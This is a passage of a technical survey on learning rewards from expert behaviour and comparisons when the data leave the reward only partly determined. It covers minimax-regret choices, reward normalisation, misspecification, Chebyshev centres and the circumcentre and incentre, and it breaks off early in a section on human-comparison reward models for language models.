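An expert's uncertainty can also help narrow down the reward. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell studied people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds 10%. If a doctor declines to treat at 9% and treats at 11%, the ratio must be between about 8 and 10. The decisions of a doctor with perfect tests would not reveal the ratio, because that doctor would treat exactly the sick patients whatever it was.

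Laidlaw and Russell proved in 2021 that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that this can hold even for some decision makers who are not optimal. This seems useful for choosing which records to collect, since doctors' hardest cases would reveal more about their priorities than routine ones. However, the analyst must know what the doctor knew. If the doctor thought the 11% patient had a 30% chance of illness, the inferred ratio would be wrong.

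### Estimating the whole set

With limited data, an analyst has to estimate the expert's policy and the transition probabilities, so the feasible set itself is uncertain. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues used a formula that builds every feasible reward for an optimal expert from state values and action penalties. An analyst can put the estimated policy and transitions into this formula and study how errors in the estimates change the set. Later work on reward centroids used the same formula.

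Metelli, Filippo Lazzati and Marcello Restelli followed this in 2023 with a lower limit on the data that any method needs. They measured error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. With S states, A actions and H steps, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires a number of samples of order

(H³ · S · A / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)).

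Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many, and doubling the number of states takes almost four times as many when S is large. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves this limit up to logarithmic factors, but the learner must be able to try any action in any state on demand.

Such a guarantee also limits the extra regret from applying a worst-case rule to the estimated set instead of the true one. Suppose that each reward in either set is within ε, in every entry, of some reward in the other. In a task of H steps, replacing a reward with its counterpart changes any policy's return by at most Hε and its regret by at most 2Hε. The minimax-regret policy for the estimated set therefore has a maximum regret over the true set that is at most 4Hε above the lowest possible. For ten steps and an ε of 0.001,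 this bound is 0.04.

If the recorded data never include some actions, even unlimited records cannot determine the set of rewards that fit. In 2024, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proposed estimating two sets instead. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model compatible with the records, and the larger contains those that fit under at least one. A designer who wants a guarantee has to use the larger set.

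Listing a set of rewards becomes impractical when there are very many states, so the same three researchers suggested scoring individual rewards by how far the expert falls short of optimal under each one. For a class of problems in which known features describe both rewards and transitions, the data needed doesn't grow with the number of states. A designer can then check a particular reward efficiently, but applying a worst-case rule still requires searching among all the rewards that pass.

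### The scale of the reward

An optimal expert's behaviour stays the same if every reward doubles, and so do perfect comparisons. A feasible set based only on such feedback is a cone, which contains every positive multiple of each reward in it. Regret grows in proportion to the reward:

R(π; c · r) = c · R(π; r).

Because the feasible rewards form a cone, they can be scaled up without limit, and regret scales with them. A policy's largest regret is therefore zero if the policy is optimal for every feasible reward, and infinite otherwise. Unless such a policy exists, all policies tie at infinity, so the designer has to normalise the rewards before using minimax regret to choose a policy.

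The normalisation can decide the result. Suppose a person always picked restaurant C when A, B, C and D were available. C and D have since closed, so an assistant must book A or B. Other evidence has narrowed the possible rewards for A, B, C and D to multiples of (3, 0, 4, 0) or (0, 2, 2, 2). Both fit the person's choices, because no restaurant scores higher than C under either.

| Normalisation | Regret of A under the second reward | Regret of B under the first reward | Choice | Share of A if the assistant can randomise |
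|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward is 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | B | 43% |
| Rewards sum to 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | A | 56% |
| Mean is 0 and squares sum to 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 | B | 42% |

A common alternative is to require only that every reward is between 0 and 1. This gives the same result as the first row, because regret is greatest at the largest multiple that fits in that range. Each of these conventions assumes something about how strongly the person would feel about A and B under either reward, and the person's choice of C provides no evidence about that.

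Noisy choices can supply a scale for the reward, and the analyst doesn't need to know the temperature β exactly. If β can be anywhere from 1 to 3 for every candidate reward, each policy's largest regret is three times what it would be with β equal to 1, so the minimax-regret choice is the same. This no longer holds if some candidate rewards go with a higher temperature than others, or if the analyst also imposes fixed limits on the rewards.

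### When the assumed link is wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also find that temperature is the only assumption that is harmless to get wrong. They study how far a learned reward can be from the true one when the analyst has the wrong model of the expert. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts due to shaping and redistribution, then put both on the same scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

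A wrong temperature produces a distance of 0, since it affects only the reward's scale. But if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. These results cover optimal, softmax and entropy-regularised experts in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The offer with a delayed cost shows how this can happen. The expert's discount factor is 0.9, so the offer is worth 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. If the analyst assumes 0.95, the acceptance rate implies x − 0.95y = −1, where x is the immediate reward and y is the delayed cost. One solution is x = 94 and y = 100. With the expert's own discount factor, those values make the offer worth 94 − 0.9 × 100 = 4, so an assistant would accept an offer that the expert dislikes.

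That error depends on allowing very large rewards. If the analyst knows that y is between 0 and 10, the value of the offer under the expert's discount factor is off by at most 0.5, which isn't enough to reverse the decision. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

They also prove that slightly wrong data about the expert's policy can lead to a reward at almost the greatest possible distance. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.04 in favour of an action means that the expert takes it 51% of the time. If the analyst measures 49%, the learned reward has the opposite sign, but choosing the wrong action would lose only 0.04. The distance ignores how strong the expert's preferences are, so it can be large even when the possible regret is small. This kind of error is still serious for someone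 who wants to know what a person prefers, but less so for a designer who minimises regret on a fixed scale.

The data often don't determine the discount factor either. Abbring and Daljord (2020) note that researchers usually fix it at some value, and that an exclusion restriction, such as assuming that some variable affects future payoffs but not present ones, doesn't generally narrow it to a single value. Choosing it therefore requires other evidence, and the learned reward can depend heavily on the choice.

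The assumed shape of the noise also matters. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that analysts rely on this assumption both when estimating payoffs and when forecasting behaviour. In the bus example, switching from the softmax model to normal noise with the same standard deviation would change the forecast after a payment of 1 only from 40% to 39%. The effect can be larger for a manager who replaces just 1% of engines. After a payment of 3, the forecast for that manager is 17% under the softmax model and 25% under normal noise.

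People may not have a constant discount factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, someone might value a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its size. One step before a choice between 5 at once and 8 a step later, they value the options at 2.5 and about 2.67, so they plan to wait for the 8. When the choice arrives, the values are 5 and 4, and they take the 5. In further work published in 2025, Skalse and Abate showed that behaviour under non-exponential discounting generally doesn't provide enough information to find the optimal policy, even if the analyst models the discounting correctly.

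In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that when an analyst doesn't know how rational a person is, any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of planning. For example, the manager who keeps 80% of engines could prefer keeping them and usually act on that preference, prefer replacing them and usually do the opposite, or not care and keep engines out of habit.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the reward, because absurd combinations of planner and reward can be as simple as sensible ones. A planner that always takes the worst action is hardly more complicated to describe than one that always takes the best. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the analyst has to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and most are probably reasonable.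 The result shows that a learner without these assumptions could not find preferences from behaviour alone, but not that preferences are unknowable.

### The price of a wider set

A designer who doubts an assumption can relax it until the true reward is almost certain to be in the set. Take a task with no fixed end, rewards between 0 and 1 and an assumed discount factor of 0.9, so that no return exceeds 10. If the expert's discount factor is actually 0.901, no return changes by more than

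1/(1 − 0.901) − 1/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.1.

An expert who is optimal at a discount factor of 0.901 is therefore within 0.1 of optimal at 0.9, and allowing that much slack keeps the true reward in the set. But if the expert's discount factor could be as high as 0.95, the same calculation requires a slack of 10, and the demonstrations then exclude no rewards. This bound is cautious, and keeping a separate feasible set for each plausible discount factor would exclude more rewards.

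Allowing for an imperfect expert weakens the guarantee. Suppose an expert chooses a over b in a single decision, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expert may fall short of optimal by up to t. The advantage of a then lies between −t and 1. A designer who can randomise should choose a with probability 1/(1 + t), which limits the regret to t/(1 + t).

| Slack t | Probability of choosing a | Largest regret |
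|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

If the expert was right and a is better by 0.6, a designer who allowed a slack of 0.5 loses 0.2 on average. A designer who allowed no slack would lose nothing, but would have promised zero regret without any protection against the expert's mistakes. If randomising isn't possible, the designer chooses a for every slack below 1, so the wider set doesn't reduce performance and only makes the stated guarantee more accurate.

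## When the best reward or action lies outside the feasible set (2021–2026)

Reward-learning algorithms normally return a reward from the feasible set, because the data rule out all others. In January 2025, Lazzati and Metelli pointed out that the best reward to return can be one outside that set. How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the reward. A system can plan with an excluded reward and still take an action that is optimal for a feasible one. Taking an action that is optimal for no feasible reward goes further, and it happens under different conditions.

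### A prediction that matches neither reward

Suppose an observer wants to predict the late driver's speed on an unhurried day, which is 100 km/h under one feasible reward and 50 under the other. Predicting either speed risks an error of 50 km/h, whereas predicting 75 gives an error of 25 whichever reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the safest reward to return is one under which the driver would go 75, even though the observer knows it isn't the driver's true reward.

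They reach this conclusion from a general description of reward learning, in which an application consists of a set of possible choices x and a loss L(r, x), which is what choosing x would cost if r were the true reward. The robust rule is then to

choose x to minimise max L(r, x),

where the maximum runs over every feasible r. In planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret, so this is minimax regret. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, x is a number and the loss is the size of the error.

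Sometimes x has to be a reward, perhaps because nobody knows yet which trajectories or policies the system will need to evaluate. The loss then acts as a distance between rewards, and the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any member. Different losses give different centres, so a designer with two applications may need two rewards from the same feedback.

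The January paper made this choice of reward its main result. The revised version treats it as a special case and puts most of the details in an appendix. The version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, doesn't mention excluded rewards in its abstract. It presents the robust rule as a way to carry out an application, which seems the more useful emphasis.

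### How much the centre can help

The radius of the feasible set is the greatest distance from its Chebyshev centre to any member. The diameter is the greatest distance between two members, which is the worst loss a designer risks by picking a feasible reward arbitrarily. In the driver example, the radius is 25 and the diameter is 50.

If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), the radius is at least half the diameter. The route between the two most distant members via the centre consists of two parts, neither longer than the radius. For ordinary straight-line distance, Lazzati and Metelli use a theorem that Heinrich Jung published in 1901. With n reward entries,

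radius ≤ √(n / (2(n + 1))) · diameter.

For an equilateral triangle with sides of 1, n is 2 and the radius is about 0.58. As n grows, the limit approaches 0.71. Choosing the centre therefore reduces the worst-case error by 29% to 50% compared with the worst arbitrary choice.

With straight-line distance, though, the centre of a closed convex set always lies in the set. (A set is convex if it contains every average of its members.) Moving a point from outside the set to the nearest point in it brings it closer to every member, so no outside point can be the centre. The benefit in this case comes from choosing the right feasible reward.

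Other distances can put the centre outside a convex set. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples measures distance by the largest difference in any single entry. Rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, the feasible set consists of (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and all their weighted averages. Each entry can be anything from 0 to 1, so the only reward within ½ of every member is (½, ½, ½). This centre is infeasible because its entries sum to 1.5, while those of every feasible reward sum to at least 2. With straight-line distance, the centre would be (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), which is feasible.

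If the goal is to report each entry as accurately as possible, (½, ½, ½) is the right answer. But it violates a joint constraint on the entries that is known from the data, so it would be a poor basis for predicting their total.

### Planning through a reward, and the problem of ties

A designer may give the learned reward to an ordinary planner, which returns some optimal policy for it. If several policies are optimal, the designer might not control which one the planner returns. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define the planning loss of a learned reward as the largest regret, under the true reward, of any policy that is optimal for the learned one.

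Under this loss, the diameter can be much larger than the radius. Suppose the feasible set contains every reward under which an expert's policy is optimal. It includes the zero reward, which makes all policies optimal, so a planner given the zero reward could return the worst policy available. In a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can then be as high as H, which is the diameter. The radius is 0 because a reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one leads the planner to return that policy, which is optimal under every feasible reward.

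This is a good reason not to choose a feasible reward arbitrarily, but it doesn't justify leaving the feasible set, because a reward whose only optimal policy is the expert's is also feasible. Ng and Russell's heuristic is already meant to avoid ties between the expert's policy and others, by selecting a reward that makes the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives.

Another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples does require an excluded reward. A designer must choose one of three actions.

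| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Action 3 has a regret of 0.5 under either r1 or r2, while each of the other two actions could have a regret of 1. If only r1 and r2 are feasible, no feasible reward makes action 3 optimal. If all their weighted averages are feasible too, the equal-weight average makes action 3 optimal but ties it with the other two, so a planner could still return action 1. A reward that makes action 3 the only optimal choice has to lie outside the feasible set.

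However, the best reward can lie only just outside the feasible set. Adding 0.001 to action 3's entry in the halfway reward is enough. This excluded reward only breaks the tie in favor of action 3, which is already optimal for a feasible reward, so a designer who can choose the action directly doesn't need it.

Choosing a policy directly can also be better than choosing any reward. Without action 3, a coin toss between the other two actions has an expected regret of 0.5. No reward, feasible or not, makes the coin toss the only optimal policy, because return is linear in occupancy, so if a mixture of two policies is optimal, each of them is optimal too. A planner that breaks ties badly could choose either action alone and incur a regret of 1.

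The right mixture also depends on how large the regrets are. In the earlier decision, action 1 scores 1 and action 2 scores 0 under one reward, while under the other they score 1 − Δ and 1. Mixing the two actions equally, as Lazzati and Metelli suggest, has a regret of ½ under the first reward. The minimax-regret mixture takes action 2 with probability Δ/(1 + Δ), which is also its largest regret. Both are about 0.01 if Δ is 0.01.

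### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much higher one policy's return is than another's. The feedback can include demonstrations from experts who fall short of optimal by at most a known amount, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate each policy's occupancy by counting how often each action appears in each state at each step of the recorded trajectories.
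2. Explore each environment in which an expert acted and estimate its transition probabilities. The algorithm needs them to work out the best return the expert could have achieved under a candidate reward.
3. Search the feasible set for the reward under which the first policy's advantage over the second is smallest. Call this advantage m. The search alternates between changing the reward to lower the advantage and raising the penalties on any feedback that the reward violates.
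4. Search in the same way for the largest advantage, M.
5. Report (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

The midpoint is the robust choice because moving towards either end of the interval increases the distance to the other end. Both searches are convex problems, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

With high probability, the error of the estimate exceeds the best possible guarantee by at most ε, and the reported largest error is also accurate to within ε. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of trajectories needed from each policy is at most of order

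S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ξ²),

ignoring logarithms. Exploring an expert's environment can take up to about S times as many. The constant ξ comes from an assumption that at least one reward satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin of ξ. No reward can make an expert better than optimal, so the theorem requires the designer to allow each expert a shortfall of at least ξ. It doesn't cover experts whom the designer assumes to be exactly optimal.

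The bound shows that the amount of data needed grows polynomially, but it is a poor guide to practice. For the toy road, which has 12 states, three actions and five steps, the expression is already about 1.1 billion when ε and ξ are both 0.1.

The experiment on that road used exact inputs, so it tested the optimisation but not how much data the method needs. After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL had found that the advantage of steering right lay between −0.62 and 1.02, and it returned 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. The true advantage is 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to about 1.01, or up to 1.64 if the true advantage had been at one end of the interval and the chosen reward's advantage at the other.

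Rob-ReL halves the worst-case error here, but the feedback still doesn't determine which policy the person prefers.

In the January version, the algorithm also returned a reward that produces the estimate. This reward gave 0.62 to the ball, 0.48 to the square and 0.02 to the triangle, whose true values are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. It is the average of the two rewards at the ends of the interval. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the feasible set in this problem is convex, so the average is feasible and the paper's own algorithm never has to use a reward outside the set.

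### Why a worst-case policy is usually optimal for a feasible reward

The same holds for planning under fairly general conditions. If the feasible set is convex and compact (closed and bounded), returns are linear in the reward and the designers can randomise, every maximin or minimax-regret policy is optimal for at least one feasible reward.

For maximin, the minimax theorem gives

max over π of min over r of J(π; r) = min over r of max over π of J(π; r).

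Call this value v. A maximin policy has a return of at least v under every feasible reward. Let r* be a feasible reward that achieves the minimum on the right, so no policy has a return above v under r*. The maximin policy therefore has a return of exactly v under r*, so it is optimal for r*.

A minimax-regret policy is a best response to a least favourable prior over the feasible rewards. By Ramachandran and Amir's proof, it therefore has the highest return under that prior's mean reward. If the feasible set is closed and convex, it contains this mean, so the policy is optimal for a feasible reward.

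In the example with policies A to D, the least favourable prior for regret puts probability 5/9 on r1. Under the mean reward for this prior, A and C both return about 5.56, D returns 5.5 and B returns about 3.56. The minimax-regret policy, which uses C with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9, is therefore optimal for the mean reward. A alone is also optimal, but its largest regret is 8, compared with about 3.56 for the mixture. An ordinary planner given only the mean reward could choose A, so the designers need to keep the mixture itself.

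Adding all averages of its members to a non-convex feasible set does not change which policy either rule chooses. A policy's return under an average of rewards is the average of its returns under those rewards, so it is at least as high as the lowest of those returns. Regret is a convex function of the reward, so a policy's regret under an average of rewards is at most the average of its regrets. The added rewards therefore never make the worst case worse. Even without convexity, the chosen policy is E-admissible, meaning it has the highest expected return under some prior over feasible rewards, though perhaps not under any single feasible reward.

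### Which feasible sets are convex

Most of the usual kinds of feedback give convex sets, and combining them preserves convexity.

| What the designer knows | Convex? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is optimal, or within t of optimal | Yes | Each rival policy gives one linear inequality |
| A person prefers one trajectory or policy to another | Yes | One linear inequality |
| The probability of picking one trajectory, under the Bradley-Terry model | Yes | One linear equation |
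| The choice probabilities of an entropy-regularised expert, with β known or within a range | Yes | The rewards are linear in β and in the unknown shaping credits |
| Upper and lower bounds on each reward | Yes | Linear inequalities |
| The expert made a mistake of at least t | Not always | Different rewards can make different alternatives better |
| The discount factor lies within a range | Not always | The set combines a separate set for each discount factor |
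| The reward is one of several candidates | No | Averages of the candidates are missing |

When feedback reports only that a choice was a mistake, the average of the feasible rewards can itself be infeasible. Suppose a passenger says that the car should not have taken the motorway because another route was better by 1, but doesn't say which. If there are two other routes, rewards of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the motorway listed first, both fit this report. Their average, (0, 0.5, 0.5), does not, because each alternative is better than the motorway by only 0.5.

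Normalisation can also make the set of rewards non-convex. The rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a highest entry of 1 and squares that sum to 1, but their average, (½, ½), satisfies neither condition. Requiring the entries to sum to 1 instead keeps the set convex. Since the normalisation can change the minimax-regret choice, convexity is convenient but doesn't justify one scale over another.

A neural network may be unable to represent the average of two rewards even if it can represent each one. So when Zhou and Li's method searches over the rewards a network can represent, it can find a good policy that is optimal for none of them.

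### When the conditions fail

The driver's two rewards show what happens without convexity. Suppose a car will drive the person on an unhurried day, and their satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from their ideal speed, which is either 50 or 100. Driving at 75 loses 625 in either case, while a coin toss between 50 and 100 loses 1,250 on average. Both worst-case rules select 75. That speed is optimal for the average of the two rewards but for neither reward alone, so whether the choice lies inside or outside the feasible set depends only on whether the designer counts the average as feasible.

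The best choice also depends on the shape of the reward. If satisfaction falls with the square root of the distance, 75 loses 5 either way, while the coin toss loses about 3.5 on average. Being wrong by 50 loses about 7, not much more than being wrong by 25, so choosing 75 gives up the chance of being exactly right for little protection. Driving at 75 is optimal for neither reward and for no average of them. The observer who only wanted to predict the speed should still say 75, because the loss there is the error in km/h, so the best prediction can differ from the best action even when the two feasible rewards are the same.

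Randomising matters in the next example, in which both worst-case rules can choose an option that is optimal for no average of the rewards.

| Option | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the coin toss, maximin and minimax regret both pick C. If r1 has probability p, the expected return is 10p for A and 10(1 − p) for B. One of these is always at least 5, so C is never optimal. Adding weighted averages of r1 and r2 as possible rewards doesn't make C optimal, because each average corresponds to some p. If designers can randomise, both rules pick the coin toss instead.

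Designers can almost always toss a coin, but they may have reasons not to count its average return as a guarantee, because the toss selects either A or B and the actual return could be 0. If the system makes only one irreversible decision, a designer who cares about the worst actual return will prefer C. The case for C is much weaker for a company that makes the same decision on a thousand trips, because it can use A on half of them and B on the rest, which yields an average of exactly 5 under either reward.

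A nonlinear loss can have the same effect as a ban on randomising. Suppose the designers score each decision by the square of its actual regret. C scores 36 under either reward, while the coin toss scores 0 or 100 and averages 50. C is now the best choice even though randomising is possible, and there is still no average of r1 and r2 for which C is optimal.

Sets that are not compact cause less interesting failures. If the rewards have no upper limit, regret can be infinite. If the set excludes its boundary, maximin can fail to distinguish a good option from a bad one. Suppose one option is worth 0 and another is worth an unknown amount above 0 and up to 1. The second is always better, but its return can be arbitrarily close to 0, so maximin treats the two as equally good. Including the boundary would make the 0 option optimal for one feasible reward, but it would still be a poor choice.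 Designers should use dominance to break such ties.

Taking the worst reward in each state separately can also move a policy outside the set, and this kind of departure is unjustified. Suppose a robot's direct route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces, and the data show that exactly one has a reward of −1 and the other 0. A planner that uses −1 for both chooses a detour with a total reward of −1.5, although the direct route's total is −1 under every feasible reward.

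### Should a choice be optimal for some prior?

Isaac Levi, who allowed worst-case tests only among E-admissible options, would reject option C. On this view, each prior in the set is a permissible way to settle the doubt about the reward. Someone who adopted any one of these priors would reject C, so the doubt alone doesn't seem a good reason to accept it.

The table shows the contrast with Gamma-minimax that Teddy Seidenfeld stressed. It covers three sets of priors and options A, B and C, without randomising between the options. Gamma-minimax here uses returns.

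| Probability of r1 | Lowest expected return of A or B | Lowest expected return of C | Gamma-minimax picks | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.5 | 4 | A or B | A and B |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 4 | C | A and B |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 4 | C | A and B |

When the priors range widely, only A and B are E-admissible. Their worst returns are equal, so Levi's second test cannot separate them. The designers then have to pick one arbitrarily and risk a return of 0, although C would have guaranteed 4.

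The argument against C is also weaker than it sounds. For every prior, either A or B is better than C, but neither is better for every prior. A is better than C only if p, the probability of r1, exceeds 0.4, and B is better only if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.3, for example, C returns 4 and A returns 3. The designers know that a better option exists but not which one it is. The coin toss beats C under every prior, which is a conclusive reason to reject C when the coin toss is available, but in that case the worst-case rules reject C too.

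A small difference in payoff can also change which options are E-admissible. If C returned 4.99 under both rewards, it would still be inadmissible. At 5 it becomes admissible, because it ties with A and B when p is ½. Levi's second test then selects C, so the designers get a certain return of 5 instead of risking a return of 0.

Levi's requirement also cannot be checked by comparing two options at a time. C is best for p below 0.4 when the only other option is A, and for p above 0.6 when the only other option is B. C is therefore acceptable against either one alone, but no value of p makes it best against both. Pairwise comparisons are enough when options are ranked by their lowest expected return.

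The requirement is still useful in practice. If a worst-case rule selects an option that is optimal for no prior, the designers should check whether they have overlooked a mixture or a way to alternate between options. If neither is possible, C seems a reasonable choice for someone who must avoid a return of 0. The conflict doesn't arise in standard planning problems, where policies can randomise and returns are linear.

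### The circumcentre

In other problems, the learner must choose a reward before knowing which decision it will guide. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) studies a learner who has seen an expert's best actions in several past problems and then faces a new one. For example, a system might learn from a senior doctor's treatment choices and then advise on a new patient. The cost of an action is the inner product of its known features with an unknown vector c, which acts as a reward with the sign reversed.

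Each observed choice gives linear inequalities, because no available alternative can cost less than the expert's action. Doubling c changes none of them, so Besbes and colleagues fix its length at 1 and consider only its direction. The learner picks a substitute vector and takes whatever action would be cheapest if it were the true one. If the angle θ between the substitute and the truth is below 90°, the largest possible regret in a new problem is

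sin θ,

provided that no two available actions have features more than 1 apart. From 90° upwards the largest regret is 1.

The best substitute is therefore the one with the smallest worst-case angle. Besbes and colleagues call it the circumcentre, and it is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains every consistent vector. If α is the angle between the axis and the edge of this cone, regret is at most sin α, which is 0.5 for 30° and about 0.17 for 10°.

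For every angle α, there is some set of consistent vectors for which no policy can guarantee lower regret. This doesn't make the circumcentre optimal for every set, and the guarantee has to cover every possible new problem. The comparison also leaves out randomised choices. Suppose two actions have features 1 apart and score the same under the circumcentre, but the true vector could favour either by sin α. Choosing one risks a regret of sin α, while tossing a coin between them halves the expected regret to (sin α)/2.

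In this setting, the circumcentre lies inside the consistent set if α is below 90°. The consistent vectors of length 1, together with all their averages, form a larger set that has a point nearest the origin. The cosine of the angle between that point's direction and any consistent vector is at least the point's distance from the origin. No other direction guarantees a larger cosine, so this direction is the circumcentre. Because the inequalities are linear, averages and positive multiples of consistent vectors are consistent, and so the circumcentre is too. If prior knowledge had narrowed the consistent set to two vectors, the circumcentre would lie between them and outside the set.

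A circumcentre inside the feasible set can still be close to the border, which can be a serious problem for a learner who makes many decisions. Besbes and colleagues describe a set whose circumcentre lies on its border. The learner must choose between an action and doing nothing. The action is slightly better under the circumcentre, but doing nothing is clearly better under the true vector. The learner acts, incurs regret and then sees the expert's choice, which rules out only a thin slice of the set next to the circumcentre. The new circumcentre is almost the same, so a similar decision can cause regret again, and total regret can grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

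They surround the consistent set with a smoother cone that has an elliptical cross-section, and use its axis. Each high-regret mistake then removes a substantial part of the cone. With d features and T decisions, total regret grows no faster than d⁴ · ln T. The axis need not be consistent with all the data, because the cone is larger than the consistent set. Using an excluded vector can be worthwhile here even without ties, because the learner learns more from each mistake.

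The circumcentre is harder to apply to demonstrations because an optimal expert's behaviour fits a reward of 1 everywhere and a reward of −1 everywhere equally well. These rewards point in opposite directions, so any substitute is at least 90° from one of them and the guarantee is useless. A designer can remove constants, which never affect regret in a task of fixed length, but other kinds of shaping also come in opposite pairs and can affect regret when the transitions change. The method is more promising when a few known features determine the reward, as in the example of the road with a ball, a square and a triangle.

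### The incentre

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) propose an alternative to the circumcentre in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*. They prove that even finding the consistent vector furthest from a given substitute is NP-hard in general, which makes the circumcentre hard to compute. The circumcentre also protects against the worst case for the true vector within the set, but in practice the problem is often noise in the data that define the set.

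Their alternative, the incentre, is the vector with the largest angle to the nearest vector outside the set. If the inequalities have the form a · c ≥ 0, one for each alternative that the expert rejected, the incentre solves

maximise m subject to a · c ≥ m · ‖a‖ for every a, and ‖c‖ ≤ 1.

This is a convex problem, so standard methods can solve it when the list of alternatives is not too long. The margin m is the sine of the angle to the nearest border. Any change in the data that turns each border by less than this angle leaves the incentre consistent.

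The two centres can be far apart. Suppose the consistent directions form a narrow triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), measured in degrees. The circumcentre is at (5, 0), halfway along the longest side, and every consistent direction is within 5° of it. The incentre is at about (1.2, 0.5).

| | Angle to the nearest border | Largest angle to a consistent direction | Largest regret |
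|---|---|---|---|
| Circumcentre | 0° | 5° | 0.09 |
| Incentre | 0.5° | 8.8° | 0.15 |

With accurate data, the circumcentre has the better guarantee, since the incentre's largest regret is about three quarters higher. But a tiny error in the inequality that forms the longest side could exclude the circumcentre. The incentre can tolerate errors of up to about half a degree, which is still very little. In an equilateral triangle the two centres coincide.

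The incentre also extends to data that no vector fits, where the consistent set is empty and the circumcentre is undefined. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues relax the inequalities and penalise violations, much as some classifiers allow a few examples on the wrong side of a boundary. The result is a reasonable compromise between contradictory observations, but it no longer has a guarantee over a set that contains the truth.

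If a set has an interior, its incentre always lies strictly inside it, because a vector on the border or outside has an angle of zero to the nearest excluded vector. Some feedback leaves no interior. For example, if an expert is exactly indifferent between two actions, the consistent vectors lie on a plane, with excluded vectors arbitrarily close to each one. All vectors then tie at zero, so the designer has to work within the plane to get a useful answer.

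## Decision rules for learning from human comparisons (2023–2026)

Developers usually train a language model on human feedback by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to these choices. Then they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score highly. They are therefore choosing one reward from the feasible set and planning as if it were true. Since 2023 researchers have looked for rules that take the other feasible rewards into account. The people who compare answers also often disagree with each other, a difficulty that doesn't arise when learning from a single expert's demonstrations.

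### What comparisons of answers leave open

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from people's choices without assuming that a reward produced them. With unlimited data, an analyst learns how often people pick each answer in every pair they compare. The data give no direct information about pairs that nobody compares, so any score for an unfamiliar answer depends on how the reward model generalises.

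Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds, people's choices determine the scores only up to an added constant, as with the bus manager's payoffs, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The scores can therefore show which of two answers to a medical question is better, but not whether either is good enough to send.

The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when every answer y to a prompt has some positive strength h(y), and the odds of picking y over z are h(y)/h(z). Pukdee and colleagues show that this holds automatically if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a "good" and a "bad" text generator. The learned reward is then

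r(y) = log(probability of y from the good source / probability of y from the bad source).

A developer can get a perfect fit from two generators without asking anyone what they prefer, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the reward measures what people want.

Sometimes no reward fits people's comparisons, as when they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In this example, the three answers get equal scores if all pairs are equally common. If most comparisons are between A and B, A scores highest, and if most are between B and C, B does. The developer's choice of how often to show each pair can therefore decide which answer scores highest.

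### What people judge when they compare

The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward within each clip of behaviour they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall is

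V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best total reward available from a state onwards.

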